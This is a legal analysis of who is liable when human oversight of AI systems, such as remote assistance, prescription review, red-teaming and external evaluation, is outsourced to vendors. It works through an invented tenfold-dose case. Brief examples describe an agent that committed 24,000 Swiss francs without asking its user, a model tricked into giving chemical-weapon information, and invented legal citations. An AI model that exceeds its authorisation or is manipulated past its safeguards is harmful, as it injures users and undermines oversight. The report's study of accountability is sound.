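# Liability when human oversight of AI systems is outsourced to third parties

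## What is outsourced when a company contracts out oversight of its AI?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to keep the system from causing harm. They give the system input when it can't proceed, check its outputs, attack it to find faults and judge whether it is fit for use. Companies that build or run AI systems often pay another firm to supply these people. If an overseer misses a mistake and someone is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays, which depends on tort law (the law of civil wrongs), statute and the contracts between the companies.

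In this report, the hirer is the AI developer or deployer that pays for the oversight. The oversight vendor is the outside firm the hirer pays, and the overseer is the person who does the checking, whoever employs them. An overseer failure is a harmful output or action that the overseer should have caught, stopped, escalated or reported, but did not.

Part of the demand for overseers comes from legislation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 makes the deployer assign the job to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. EU legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that even after these duties take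 effect, a regulator or client will easily see that a company assigned and trained someone, but will hardly be able to see whether that person could really overturn an output.

### Four kinds of outsourced oversight

Live help is the most immediate kind. When an automated system such as a self-driving vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request, and a person somewhere else answers within seconds. The company running the fleet pays for the helpers, trains them, writes their procedures and decides which tools they get. In response to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) wrote that the remote assistants for its driverless trucks are all its own employees, whereas Waymo described overseas helpers working through "vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision".

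These helpers usually have little power to stop anything. Aurora's give advice, which the truck's software follows only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla's have more power because they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Overseers who give live help fail when they answer wrongly or too late. The senator's office cites US crash investigators, who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Every company the office questioned had given assurances that its software would ignore dangerous advice. If that were always true, a helper's mistake could hardly cause an accident, so the incident matters for liability as well as safety.

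Reviewing individual outputs or cases puts a person between the system and its effects. In content moderation, companies such as Meta pay outside firms whose staff judge posts one by one. Medical sign-off works the same way. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI chatbot that renews repeat prescriptions. A licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the pilot's first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctors were still reviewing all the refill orders in July, and the company expected to move to full automation soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

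A second Utah company, Nolla Health, has permission to use an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, reported in October that the company plans to reduce human review in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 similar cases, the AI then prescribes directly and a physician reads every file afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

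The timing of the review determines what the reviewer can stop. A physician who must approve a prescription first can block it but cannot switch off the system. A physician who reads the file a week later can correct the treatment but cannot undo a dose the patient has already taken. The company and the state have power over the whole pilot, and in Doctronic's case the state may require changes if it sees risks. A company that buys this kind of review from a vendor can write the reviewers' checklist and set their pace.

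The typical failure is to approve something that a careful reviewer would have refused, and it can be hard to see from the figures. One of Nolla's conditions for moving to the next stage is 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians. A physician who approved everything on sight would push that number up. (The company also needs zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state, so agreement doesn't carry the whole weight.)

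Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The developer or deployer usually commissions the work and tends to control the fee, the scope, the version tested and the time allowed. Red-teamers report their findings but rarely have a veto. In Doctronic's pilot, for example, a third party's red-team report identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. The pilot continued, which may well have been right, but the red team did not make that decision.

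A red team fails when it misses a flaw it should have found, or finds one and does not report it clearly. It is difficult to prove that a team is to blame for missing a flaw, because no red team finds everything, so a surviving flaw is weak evidence of careless work.

External evaluation or audit is broader than red-teaming and covers tests or audits by an outside body of an AI model or its developer's safety practices. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is one such body. The boundary is blurry, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts red-teaming as one method of evaluation. For liability, the more useful difference is probably who receives the findings. A red team reports mainly to the company that can fix the fault, while customers, regulators and insurers may rely on an evaluator's verdict because they have no other way of checking.

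Developers pay some evaluators, and governments and charities fund others. Even an evaluator that charges no fee may run its tests on free credits from the developer. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over the infrastructure it needs, meaning computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample was small, and the study was not about commercial safety audits. But evaluators generally depend on developers for access, because developers decide who can access their models and in what form.

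An evaluator can refuse to pass a model, but this keeps the model off the market only if a law or contract makes the refusal binding. An evaluator's typical failure is to pass a system that a competent evaluation would have failed, or to stay silent about a danger it knew of.

### Who may be harmed

Outsiders, such as a child crossing the road in front of that school bus, have no contract with any of the companies. They cannot sue for breach of contract, so they depend on tort law and on whatever rights a statute gives them.

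The hirer's customers, such as passengers and patients, often have a contract with the hirer and can sometimes sue under it, though the contract may limit the hirer's liability. They seldom have any relationship with the oversight vendor and may not know it exists.

Oversight work can harm the overseers, most obviously moderators who view violent material throughout their shifts. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work among the duties that English law treats as non-delegable, meaning that the employer stays liable even if someone else performs them. But an outsourced overseer's employer is normally the vendor. To hold the company that hired the vendor liable, the overseer needs a further argument, such as that the company controlled the work.

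The strength of a negligence claim also depends on the type of injury. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that US negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A moderator with a psychological injury, or a business customer who has only lost money, may therefore have a weaker claim than a pedestrian with a broken leg.

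### What a claimant must prove, and against whom

Most of these claims will probably allege negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls it the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton's summary, its central conclusion is that familiar doctrines such as contract and negligence are generally flexible enough to handle AI disputes.

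LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists the four elements of a negligence claim in their usual American form. The first is duty, the defendant's legal obligation to the claimant to act with reasonable care. The second is breach, the defendant's failure to meet that standard. The third is causation, which requires that the breach actually caused the harm and that the connection is close enough for the law to count it. The fourth is damage, a kind of loss that the law compensates.

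Causation is hard to prove against an overseer because the overseer did not produce the bad output. The claimant has to show that a careful person in the overseer's position would have noticed the problem and had the power to act on it, and that the harm would not have happened anyway. If the overseer is an external evaluator, the claimant usually also has to show that someone acted on its verdict.

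There are five main routes to a defendant:

- The hirer's own negligence covers its own careless choices, such as picking an incompetent vendor or giving reviewers too little time.
- Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, typically an employer for an employee, and usually does not extend to an independent contractor, who sells a result and runs their own work.
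- A non-delegable duty lets the hirer contract out the performance of a task while liability for a breach stays with the hirer, as with a hospital's treatment of its patients.
- Product liability falls on those who make or supply a defective product, in some forms without any proof of carelessness.
- The vendor's own liability may run to the injured person in negligence, if the vendor owed that person a duty, and to the hirer under their contract.

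Product liability is the least settled of these for AI. Ramakrishnan notes that no US state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. EU member states must write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Bauer observes that the directive will help claimants through disclosure duties and presumptions of defect and causation that the defendant must rebut.

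Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer. Some scholars have proposed making companies vicariously liable for the "torts" of an AI itself, but Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties with this. If a human reviewer carelessly approves a bad output, the claimant can identify the reviewer as the wrongdoer and then argue about which company is liable for the reviewer's conduct.

### A running case: the tenfold dose

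In an invented case, a chain of clinics runs an AI agent that changes repeat prescriptions. A reviewer working for an oversight vendor must approve each change before it takes effect. The chain writes the script the reviewer follows and sets the hourly quota. An external evaluator has tested the agent and passed it. One day the agent proposes ten times the correct dose, the reviewer approves it in eight seconds, and a patient suffers a loss of $3 million. The vendor can pay at most $500,000, and its contract caps what it owes the chain at $250,000.

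The hypothetical agent has more freedom than Doctronic's, which is not allowed to change treatment plans. The staffing also differs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's own physicians reviewing its refills, so that pilot involves no outside vendor. Even without a vendor, the law is unclear. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, but Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

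The patient's damage is clear, and the clinic's duty to the patient probably is too. Whether the vendor owed the patient a duty is more debatable, because its contract was with the clinic. The reviewer's eight-second approval is the best evidence of breach. At that pace, a reviewer would clear 450 changes an hour. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies, recommends audits that look for approvals made too quickly for any physical check to have taken place. But the clinic set the quota, and if nobody could meet it while reading the prescriptions, the eight-second approval is evidence against the clinic as well as the reviewer.

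The patient can probably prove causation against the reviewer, because a careful check ought to catch a tenfold dose. Causation is harder to prove against the evaluator, which never saw this prescription. The patient would have to show that a competent test would have exposed the fault and that the clinic would then have fixed the agent or kept it out of use.

The vendor is largely judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages it may owe. If the vendor alone is liable, the patient collects at most $500,000 of the $3 million in damages. If the clinic has to pay the full amount, the contract lets it recover no more than $250,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least $2.75 million itself unless its own insurer or another defendant contributes. This cap does not ordinarily bind the patient, who never agreed to it.

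## When is the hirer liable for a contractor's negligence?

The patient in the running case will want to sue the clinic chain, because the vendor can pay only a sixth of the loss. The patient can argue that the chain is vicariously liable for the reviewer's carelessness, or that the chain was careless itself, for example in choosing the vendor, setting the quota or ignoring a warning. A claimant can plead both, and the quota is useful evidence for either.

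### Why employers pay and hirers usually do not

An employer can have to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if it selected, trained and supervised that employee with great care. In a 2012 English case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, usually called *Christian Brothers*, Lord Phillips gave five reasons for this rule. The employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance. The employee acts on the employer's behalf. The work is part of the employer's business. The employer created the risk by assigning the work. The employer also has at least some control over the employee.

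Later judges have narrowed the justification for the rule. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court reviewed two decades of case law and agreed with an earlier judgment that the employer's wealth and control do little to justify the rule. The court now bases it mainly on the idea that an organisation that benefits from the work of someone integrated into it should bear the cost of the wrongs that person commits in doing that work. English judges have not relied on deterrence, so a claimant in England is unlikely to succeed by arguing that liability would make hirers buy better oversight.

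A customer who hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. If a plumber floods a neighbour's flat, the neighbour normally has to sue the plumber, not the customer. Lord Bridge called this rule "trite law", and Lady Hale repeated the remark in the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). The justification is that a contractor can insure against its own mistakes and include the cost of the insurance in its price. This justification is weaker when the contractor has little money and little insurance, like the vendor in the running case, but the rule has no general exception for poor contractors.

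When oversight is outsourced, the contractor is a vendor company, and the reviewer who made the mistake is its employee. The patient therefore needs little argument to hold the vendor vicariously liable for the reviewer's negligence. To hold the chain vicariously liable too, the patient has to show that the reviewer was, in effect, also working for the chain.

### The American tests

Tort law varies between US states, but courts across the country draw on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body, sets out the common law as a series of rules. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee who pursues an independent course of conduct, without meaning to serve any purpose of the employer, is outside that scope (quoted in Ramakrishnan). For this purpose, an employee is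 an agent whose principal (the hirer) controls the manner and means of the work, or has the right to control them, even if the hirer never uses that right.

Courts apply this definition by weighing factors, and many still use the ten in the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency*. In an oversight contract, the factors tend to conflict. The chain controls the details of the work, and changing prescriptions is part of its regular business, which both suggest employment. So do the source of the tools and the length of the relationship, if the reviewers have logged in to the chain's own software every day for a year. Following a script also looks more like employment than exercising a pharmacist's independent judgement does. Other facts suggest that the vendor is an independent contractor. It is a distinct business, probably with other clients, and the chain may pay it per decision rather than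 by the hour. The contract also calls the vendor an independent contractor, a label that courts consider but don't treat as conclusive.

The vendor also hires, pays and can dismiss the reviewer. American courts have long applied the borrowed-employee doctrine to workers who have one formal employer but take orders from another company, such as an operator who comes with a rented crane. Courts usually look for the company that had the right to direct the act that caused the harm. Here the act is approving one prescription in eight seconds. The chain set the pace, but nobody at the chain told the reviewer to approve this dose. The patient's argument is weak if the vendor's team leaders supervise and correct the reviewers. It is much stronger if the vendor only handles recruitment and payroll while the chain's managers direct the reviewers day to day.

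If vicarious liability fails, the patient can still use two rules that concern the hirer's own fault. One is negligent selection. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a hirer is liable for physical harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor. The rule applies if the work is risky when done badly, or if the contractor is hired to perform a duty the hirer owes to others.

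The patient would have to show what a reasonable check would have revealed. Suppose the vendor's records from earlier clients contained thousands of approvals that took less than ten seconds, and the chain never asked to see them. That would be good evidence, because the fault the chain missed is the one that injured the patient. The claim would fail if a check would have revealed only that the vendor sends its invoices late. Some claimants have argued that hiring a contractor that can't pay damages is negligent. American courts have mostly rejected this, since a contractor with little money may still be careful. The vendor's $500,000 limit therefore probably doesn't make the chain liable by itself.

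Under the other rule, known as retained control, a hirer that keeps control over how the contractor does part of the work must use that control with reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if it does not. The hirer must have kept enough control that the contractor is not entirely free to do the work in its own way. A general right to inspect progress, receive reports, make suggestions or stop the work is not enough.

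This is probably the patient's best argument in the United States, because the chain set the quota. It would have a good defence if it had only audited a sample of decisions each month. If the quota was 400 changes an hour, reviewers had nine seconds for each one, and a jury could easily find that no careful company would demand this. An eight-second approval looks like the reviewer's own haste if the quota was 60 an hour, which allows a minute for each change. The chain also controlled the script, and if the script didn't tell reviewers to compare the new dose with the old one, that control contributed to the injury.

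A hirer can reduce its risk of liability under this rule by giving up control over the contractor's work, which a patient may not want. As stated in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, both rules cover only physical harm, so they don't help a business customer who has only lost money.

### The English test

Under English law, a hirer can be liable in ordinary negligence for its own carelessness, including carelessness in choosing a contractor. For vicarious liability, the courts use a two-stage test. They first ask whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or "akin to employment". They then ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that it can fairly count as done in the course of that role.

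The *Barclays* case concerned the first stage. The bank required job applicants to pass a medical examination, and for years it sent them to Dr Gordon Bates, who examined them at his home and filled in a form with the bank's name at the top. After Bates's death, 126 people sued the bank, alleging that he had sexually assaulted them. Two lower courts held the bank vicariously liable, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Bates had other patients and clients, received a fee for each report, could refuse an examination and no doubt had his own liability insurance. The bank had chosen the questions, but Lady Hale thought much the same would be true of contractors such as window cleaners or auditors.

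That remark helps anyone who hires an evaluator. The external evaluator in the running case tested the agent for a client that may have chosen the questions, but it presumably works for other clients and decides how to run its tests, so its position looks very much like that of Bates. In England, the chain is therefore unlikely to be vicariously liable for the evaluator's mistakes, even if the evaluator is itself liable.

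The reviewer is a harder case. In *BXB*, the UK Supreme Court listed features that may make a relationship akin to employment. They include payment, how integral the work is to the organisation, how much control the defendant has, whether the work benefits the defendant, who appoints and dismisses the worker, and whether the role fits into a hierarchy. The reviewer's work is integral to the chain's work, because no prescription changes without it. The chain also has control and benefits from the work. But the vendor pays, appoints and dismisses the reviewer, who sits in the vendor's hierarchy.

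The chain's lawyers would probably rely on *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016). The prison service was vicariously liable in that case when a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a heavy bag on a member of staff, because the prisoner's work was an integral part of its operation. But Lord Reed excluded activities entirely attributable to an independent business of the worker's "own or of a third party". An oversight vendor is such a third party if it really runs the review itself. The patient could reply that the review is not "entirely" attributable to the vendor's business. The patient could also cite Lady Hale's comment in *Barclays* that the policy reasons for vicarious liability may help courts decide whether agency workers are effectively "part and parcel" of the hirer's business.

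*Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017) also helps the patient. The council was vicariously liable for abuse by foster parents, partly because it had recruited and trained them and placed children with them to carry out its own responsibilities. A chain that trains a vendor's reviewers to check its own patients' prescriptions is somewhat similar, but the council dealt with the foster parents directly, whereas the chain deals with the reviewers through the vendor. An English court would probably not hold the chain vicariously liable if the vendor is a substantial business that supervises its own staff, but the patient has a real chance if the vendor is little more than a staffing agency.

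A labour court's finding that the hirer employs a vendor's staff, such as a Kenyan court's provisional ruling on Meta's moderators, might support an injured outsider's claim against the hirer but wouldn't necessarily settle it. In *Barclays*, Lady Hale thought that the statutory definition of a "worker" could be helpful but declined to align vicarious liability with it.

The patient can sue both companies. In *Christian Brothers*, the religious order that supplied a school's teachers and the bodies that managed the school were both vicariously liable for the same abuse. If a court likewise held both the chain and the vendor liable, the patient could recover the whole $3 million from the chain, which would be left with its $250,000 claim under the contract.

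The patient would have little trouble with the second stage, because approving prescriptions was the reviewer's job. This stage matters more when an overseer acts out of malice. In a case against the supermarket Morrisons, an internal auditor who had to send payroll data to the external auditors also posted it on a public website, in revenge for disciplinary proceedings. Morrisons was not vicariously liable. A reviewer who approved dangerous doses to ruin the clinic would raise a similar problem.

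Failing to act can also satisfy both stages. In 2015, the High Court held the Jehovah's Witnesses vicariously liable for sexual abuse that a woman had suffered as a child, and for the elders' failure to protect her after they learned that her abuser had assaulted another child. This was a kind of oversight failure, since the elders knew of a danger and did not stop it. But they were part of the organisation, so the case doesn't help a claimant get past the independent contractor rule.

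### Why nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself

Under current English law, the AI agent cannot take the reviewer's place as the careless employee in the chain. An AI is not a legal person, as Deka Chambers explains in its account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement. Mishcon de Reya adds that, on the taskforce's reasoning, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. Vicarious liability extends one person's existing liability to another, and the agent that proposed the tenfold dose has no liability to the patient that could be extended.

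Liability can still arise through a person who used the AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, an employer can be vicariously liable if an employee acted wrongfully while using AI, just as for any other mistake at work. A professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or for failing to test or validate its outputs effectively. In the running case, the reviewer acted wrongfully by failing to compare the tenfold dose with the dose the patient was taking.

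A well-known American example, though not a tort claim, is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. It did not need to decide whether ChatGPT had been negligent, because checking the citations was the lawyers' job.

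How careful a human must be depends on their role. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that a deployer's duty comes from its existing relationship with the victim and that using an AI agent does not raise the standard of care. A physician who relies on an AI must do what a reasonably competent physician would do in similar circumstances. If the chain gave a pharmacist's job to people with two days' training, the patient could similarly argue that the chain fell short of its own standard, since a careful clinic wouldn't let such people approve changes to medication.

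Oddly, if the chain had let the agent change prescriptions with no human review, there would be no reviewer whose negligence could be attributed to the chain. The patient would have to rely on product liability or on the chain's own negligence, though letting the agent work unsupervised might be strong evidence of that negligence. In California, the chain could not use the agent's autonomy as a standalone defence, because a state law, AB 316, denies that defence to those who develop, modify or use an AI system (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The law does not make the AI an employee, however, or settle how to divide the loss between the companies involved.

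### Should courts treat AI agents like contractors or employees?

Some scholars still want to apply these doctrines to AI agents. Yao argues that people and agents often divide up planning in ways that courts already know from human relationships, without claiming that an agent is a person. When a person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, or when a person carries out what an AI recommends, Yao would draw on the control test for independent contractors and the law on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. Yao compares an agent that changes its own subgoals without checking with anyone to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so great that the employer is no longer vicariously liable. Yao pairs this with strict product liability, which could put the loss on the developer.

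Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but it had never raised the sponsorship with him. Yao suggests that courts study the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its task.

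Some scholars go further and would make companies vicariously liable for an AI's own "torts". Ramakrishnan objects that this makes courts examine the wrong party's conduct. Suppose a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon by pretending to need the information for defence. The model may have been as careful as any reasonable person in its position, but its developer may have been careless because it had no monitoring that would have caught the deception. If liability depended on the model's "negligence", the developer would not be liable.

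This is a serious problem for anyone interested in oversight, because the court would overlook the missing monitor. Defenders can reply that courts could apply vicarious liability in addition to ordinary negligence, and Ramakrishnan accepts that the example doesn't rule this out. But vicarious liability would still create a bad incentive. A developer might have to choose between training a model to refuse suspicious requests and having people verify users' identities before giving them access to a less restricted model. Even if verification prevented at least as much harm, liability for the model's own behaviour would give the developer a reason to prefer refusals.

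It is also hard to say when a model has been negligent. One could compare a medical model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if nearly all of them use the same model, its errors become theirs and it can never fall below the standard. There may be no human group to compare with a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability would have one advantage. Because negligence law rarely covers purely economic harm, the victim of an AI agent's fraud may have no claim against a careless developer. Vicarious liability could fill much of that gap if courts treated the fraud as the agent's intentional tort. But it wouldn't apply to a testing firm that had grossly failed to discover the model's tendency to commit fraud, since the model was never acting for that firm. Ramakrishnan would rather extend the duty of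 care in negligence, which can apply to several companies at once.

Yao's narrower proposal avoids some of these objections because it uses the contractor test to determine who controlled what and doesn't require a model to be negligent. Its weakness in cases of outsourced oversight is probably a lack of evidence. The log of an interaction between a user and an agent can show that the agent went beyond its task, but it may not show that a reviewer at another company had nine seconds to notice, or who set that limit.

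### When reviewers raise the alarm and the company does nothing

A hirer's own negligence is easiest to separate from a contractor's when the contractor's reviewers did their job. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are about an alleged failure by the company rather than its reviewers, although those reviewers seem to have been OpenAI's own staff. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher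 at a school, and then herself.

The parents of a girl critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada filed an early lawsuit against OpenAI in March, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). By then, OpenAI had said that it considered alerting the police. The families of seven other victims sued in April. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. Later that month, the province of British Columbia brought its own suit in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

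According to IBTimes UK, one of the suits alleges that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the posts, saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leadership refused. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the head of global affairs had no part in the original decision, and that the Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviewed the conversations, reports to him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

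If the plaintiffs' account is right, the reviewers weren't negligent, so OpenAI can't be vicariously liable for negligence on their part. The complaint is about what the company did with the reviewers' recommendation. Even if the reviewers had worked for a vendor, the independent contractor rule would make no difference to this part of the case, because the decision not to call the police would still have been OpenAI's. The plaintiffs separately accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting.

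The plaintiffs face other obstacles. American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect others from a third person's violence unless a special relationship exists. The California Supreme Court found such a relationship in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which concerned a therapist whose patient had threatened to kill someone, but a chatbot company's relationship with a user is rather different. OpenAI has said publicly that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That may help the plaintiffs show what a careful company would do, but it doesn't by itself create a legal duty to do it. To prove causation, they must also show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting, which happened about eight months after the first alert.

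With an outside vendor, the hirer's liability would depend largely on whether the warning reached the hirer. If the vendor's reviewers sent it to the hirer and a manager there rejected it, the hirer knew of the danger and made its own choice. If a supervisor at the vendor closed the case without passing the warning on, the hirer could say it never knew. The claimant would then have to argue either that the vendor was acting as the hirer's agent, so the law should treat the vendor's knowledge as the hirer's, or that the hirer had carelessly designed the procedure for urgent cases.

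In the running case, the reviewer might instead have reported a tenfold dose the week before, and a manager at the chain might have decided to keep the agent running. The patient could then sue the chain for that decision without proving who employed the reviewer. If the vendor had done everything it promised, the chain would probably have no claim against the vendor, even for the $250,000.

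## Which oversight duties stay with the hirer whatever the contract says?

In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. She alleged negligence by the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, both supplied by an independent contractor that provided lessons to the local council. The council was not vicariously liable for the contractor's staff. However, in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that, on the facts alleged, the council owed her a non-delegable duty to ensure that her lessons were carefully taught and supervised, whoever it hired to do so.

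An overseer's job is much like that of the lifeguard, who was there to notice trouble and act on it while the teacher gave the lesson. Lady Hale thought keeping the children safe was an essential part of any swimming lesson, so the council would normally be liable for the lifeguard's carelessness as well as the teacher's.

Choosing the contractor carefully is therefore no defence, but the council would not be liable if the teacher and the lifeguard had both taken reasonable care. The Supreme Court did not decide whether they had, because the lower courts had rejected this part of the claim before trial. The case had to go back to the High Court for findings of fact.

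Lady Hale explained the result with three imaginary ten-year-olds, all injured through the same kind of carelessness at the pool. One attends an expensive private school, which has a contract with her parents. Another attends a council school that employs its own swimming staff and is vicariously liable for them. The third attends a small state-funded school that uses a contractor. Lady Hale thought the public would be perplexed if the third girl alone could not sue her school. Patients could be just as perplexed if their rights depended on whether a clinic's prescription checkers worked for the clinic or for a vendor.

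### Testing the running case against *Woodland*

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, wanted to stop the exception from swallowing the rule about independent contractors. He put aside some older cases about hazardous work and public roads, and found that the rest had five features in common:

- The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, like a patient, a child, a prisoner or someone in a care home.
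- Before the accident, the claimant was already in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and this relationship gave the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
- The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or passes it to someone else.
- The defendant has passed on a function that is an integral part of its duty, along with its care of the claimant and the control that goes with it.
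- The contractor was negligent in performing that function, rather than in some side matter.

The patient who received the tenfold dose depends on the clinic chain, did not choose the oversight vendor and has probably never heard of it. The duty can arise from care without custody, so it can cover someone renewing a prescription from home. The Court of Appeal has since applied the doctrine to an outpatient. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), it held that the owner of a dental practice owed a non-delegable duty to a patient whom self-employed dentists had treated there, although he was not vicariously liable for them. The chain could therefore be liable to the patient even if it is not vicariously liable.

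The chain might also argue that it outsourced only a check, and that the reviewer never treated anybody. The lifeguard comparison is a good reply. No dose changes until the reviewer approves it, so the reviewer has the final say over what the patient takes, and the approval is what went wrong. Losing a laptop containing the patient's records would look more like a side matter. An English court would probably hold the chain liable for the reviewer's negligence, even if the chain had chosen the vendor carefully and set a reasonable quota.

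The doctrine is less likely to make the chain liable for the external evaluator, because the evaluator tested the agent before it reached this patient and never had any patient in its care. The chain could still be liable for its own carelessness in relying on a poor test.

Which company hires the reviewers also matters. If the agent's developer had hired them and sold the agent and the review to the chain as a package, the patient would still have been in the chain's care, not the developer's. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that rejected a claim on similar grounds, where a hospital had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory for someone it was not treating and was not liable for the laboratory's negligence.

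A hirer can also avoid liability by showing that it undertook only to arrange a service, not to provide it. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital's negligence towards a soldier's family because it had only arranged their treatment there. A council was not liable for a taxi firm that drove children to school because its duty was to arrange and pay for transport. A clinic could try this by telling patients that it will "arrange an independent check" of their prescriptions. But a court would probably look at what the clinic had actually taken on, and a chain that runs the agent and writes the reviewers' script is doing more than arranging a check.

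Conventus Law's *New world order* gives a hypothetical case closer to real outsourcing. A woman has a routine mammogram at an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals. The Trust sends the images to an outside supplier, whose AI marks them as normal, but they later turn out to show signs of cancer. The Trust may well want her to sue the supplier rather than the Trust. After *Woodland*, she has a good argument that reading the images was part of the care the Trust had undertaken to give her, and that the Trust is therefore liable if the supplier was negligent.

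A contract between hirer and vendor does not change what the hirer owes an injured person. Lord Blackburn said in 1881 that a hirer may bargain for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses, but remains liable to the people its contractor injures. English legislation also prevents businesses from excluding liability for personal injury caused by negligence, so the chain could not use its terms with patients to avoid that liability.

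In the running case, removing the $250,000 cap on what the vendor owes the chain would get the chain at most another $250,000, because the vendor can pay only $500,000 in total. In 1956, the legal scholar Glanville Williams objected to non-delegable duties, arguing in part that contractors are often richer than the people who hire them. Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance, which describes this vendor well.

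### The American categories

American courts also recognise non-delegable duties, but they have no equivalent of Lord Sumption's five features. The Restatements list separate situations in which a hirer is liable for a contractor's negligence. Some involve dangerous work, such as blasting, or a job that carries a special risk unless someone takes particular precautions. Others involve places, such as premises open to the public. A hirer can also be liable if a statute or regulation requires it to provide a specific safeguard and its contractor fails to do so, or if people accept a service reasonably believing that the hirer itself is providing it.

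The last of these could help the patient in the running case. A patient who deals only with a clinic will probably assume that its own staff check the prescriptions. American courts have often used this reasoning, or the closely related doctrine of apparent agency, against hospitals whose emergency doctors were contractors. States differ. The chain could also weaken the argument by clearly telling patients beforehand that an outside firm does the checking.

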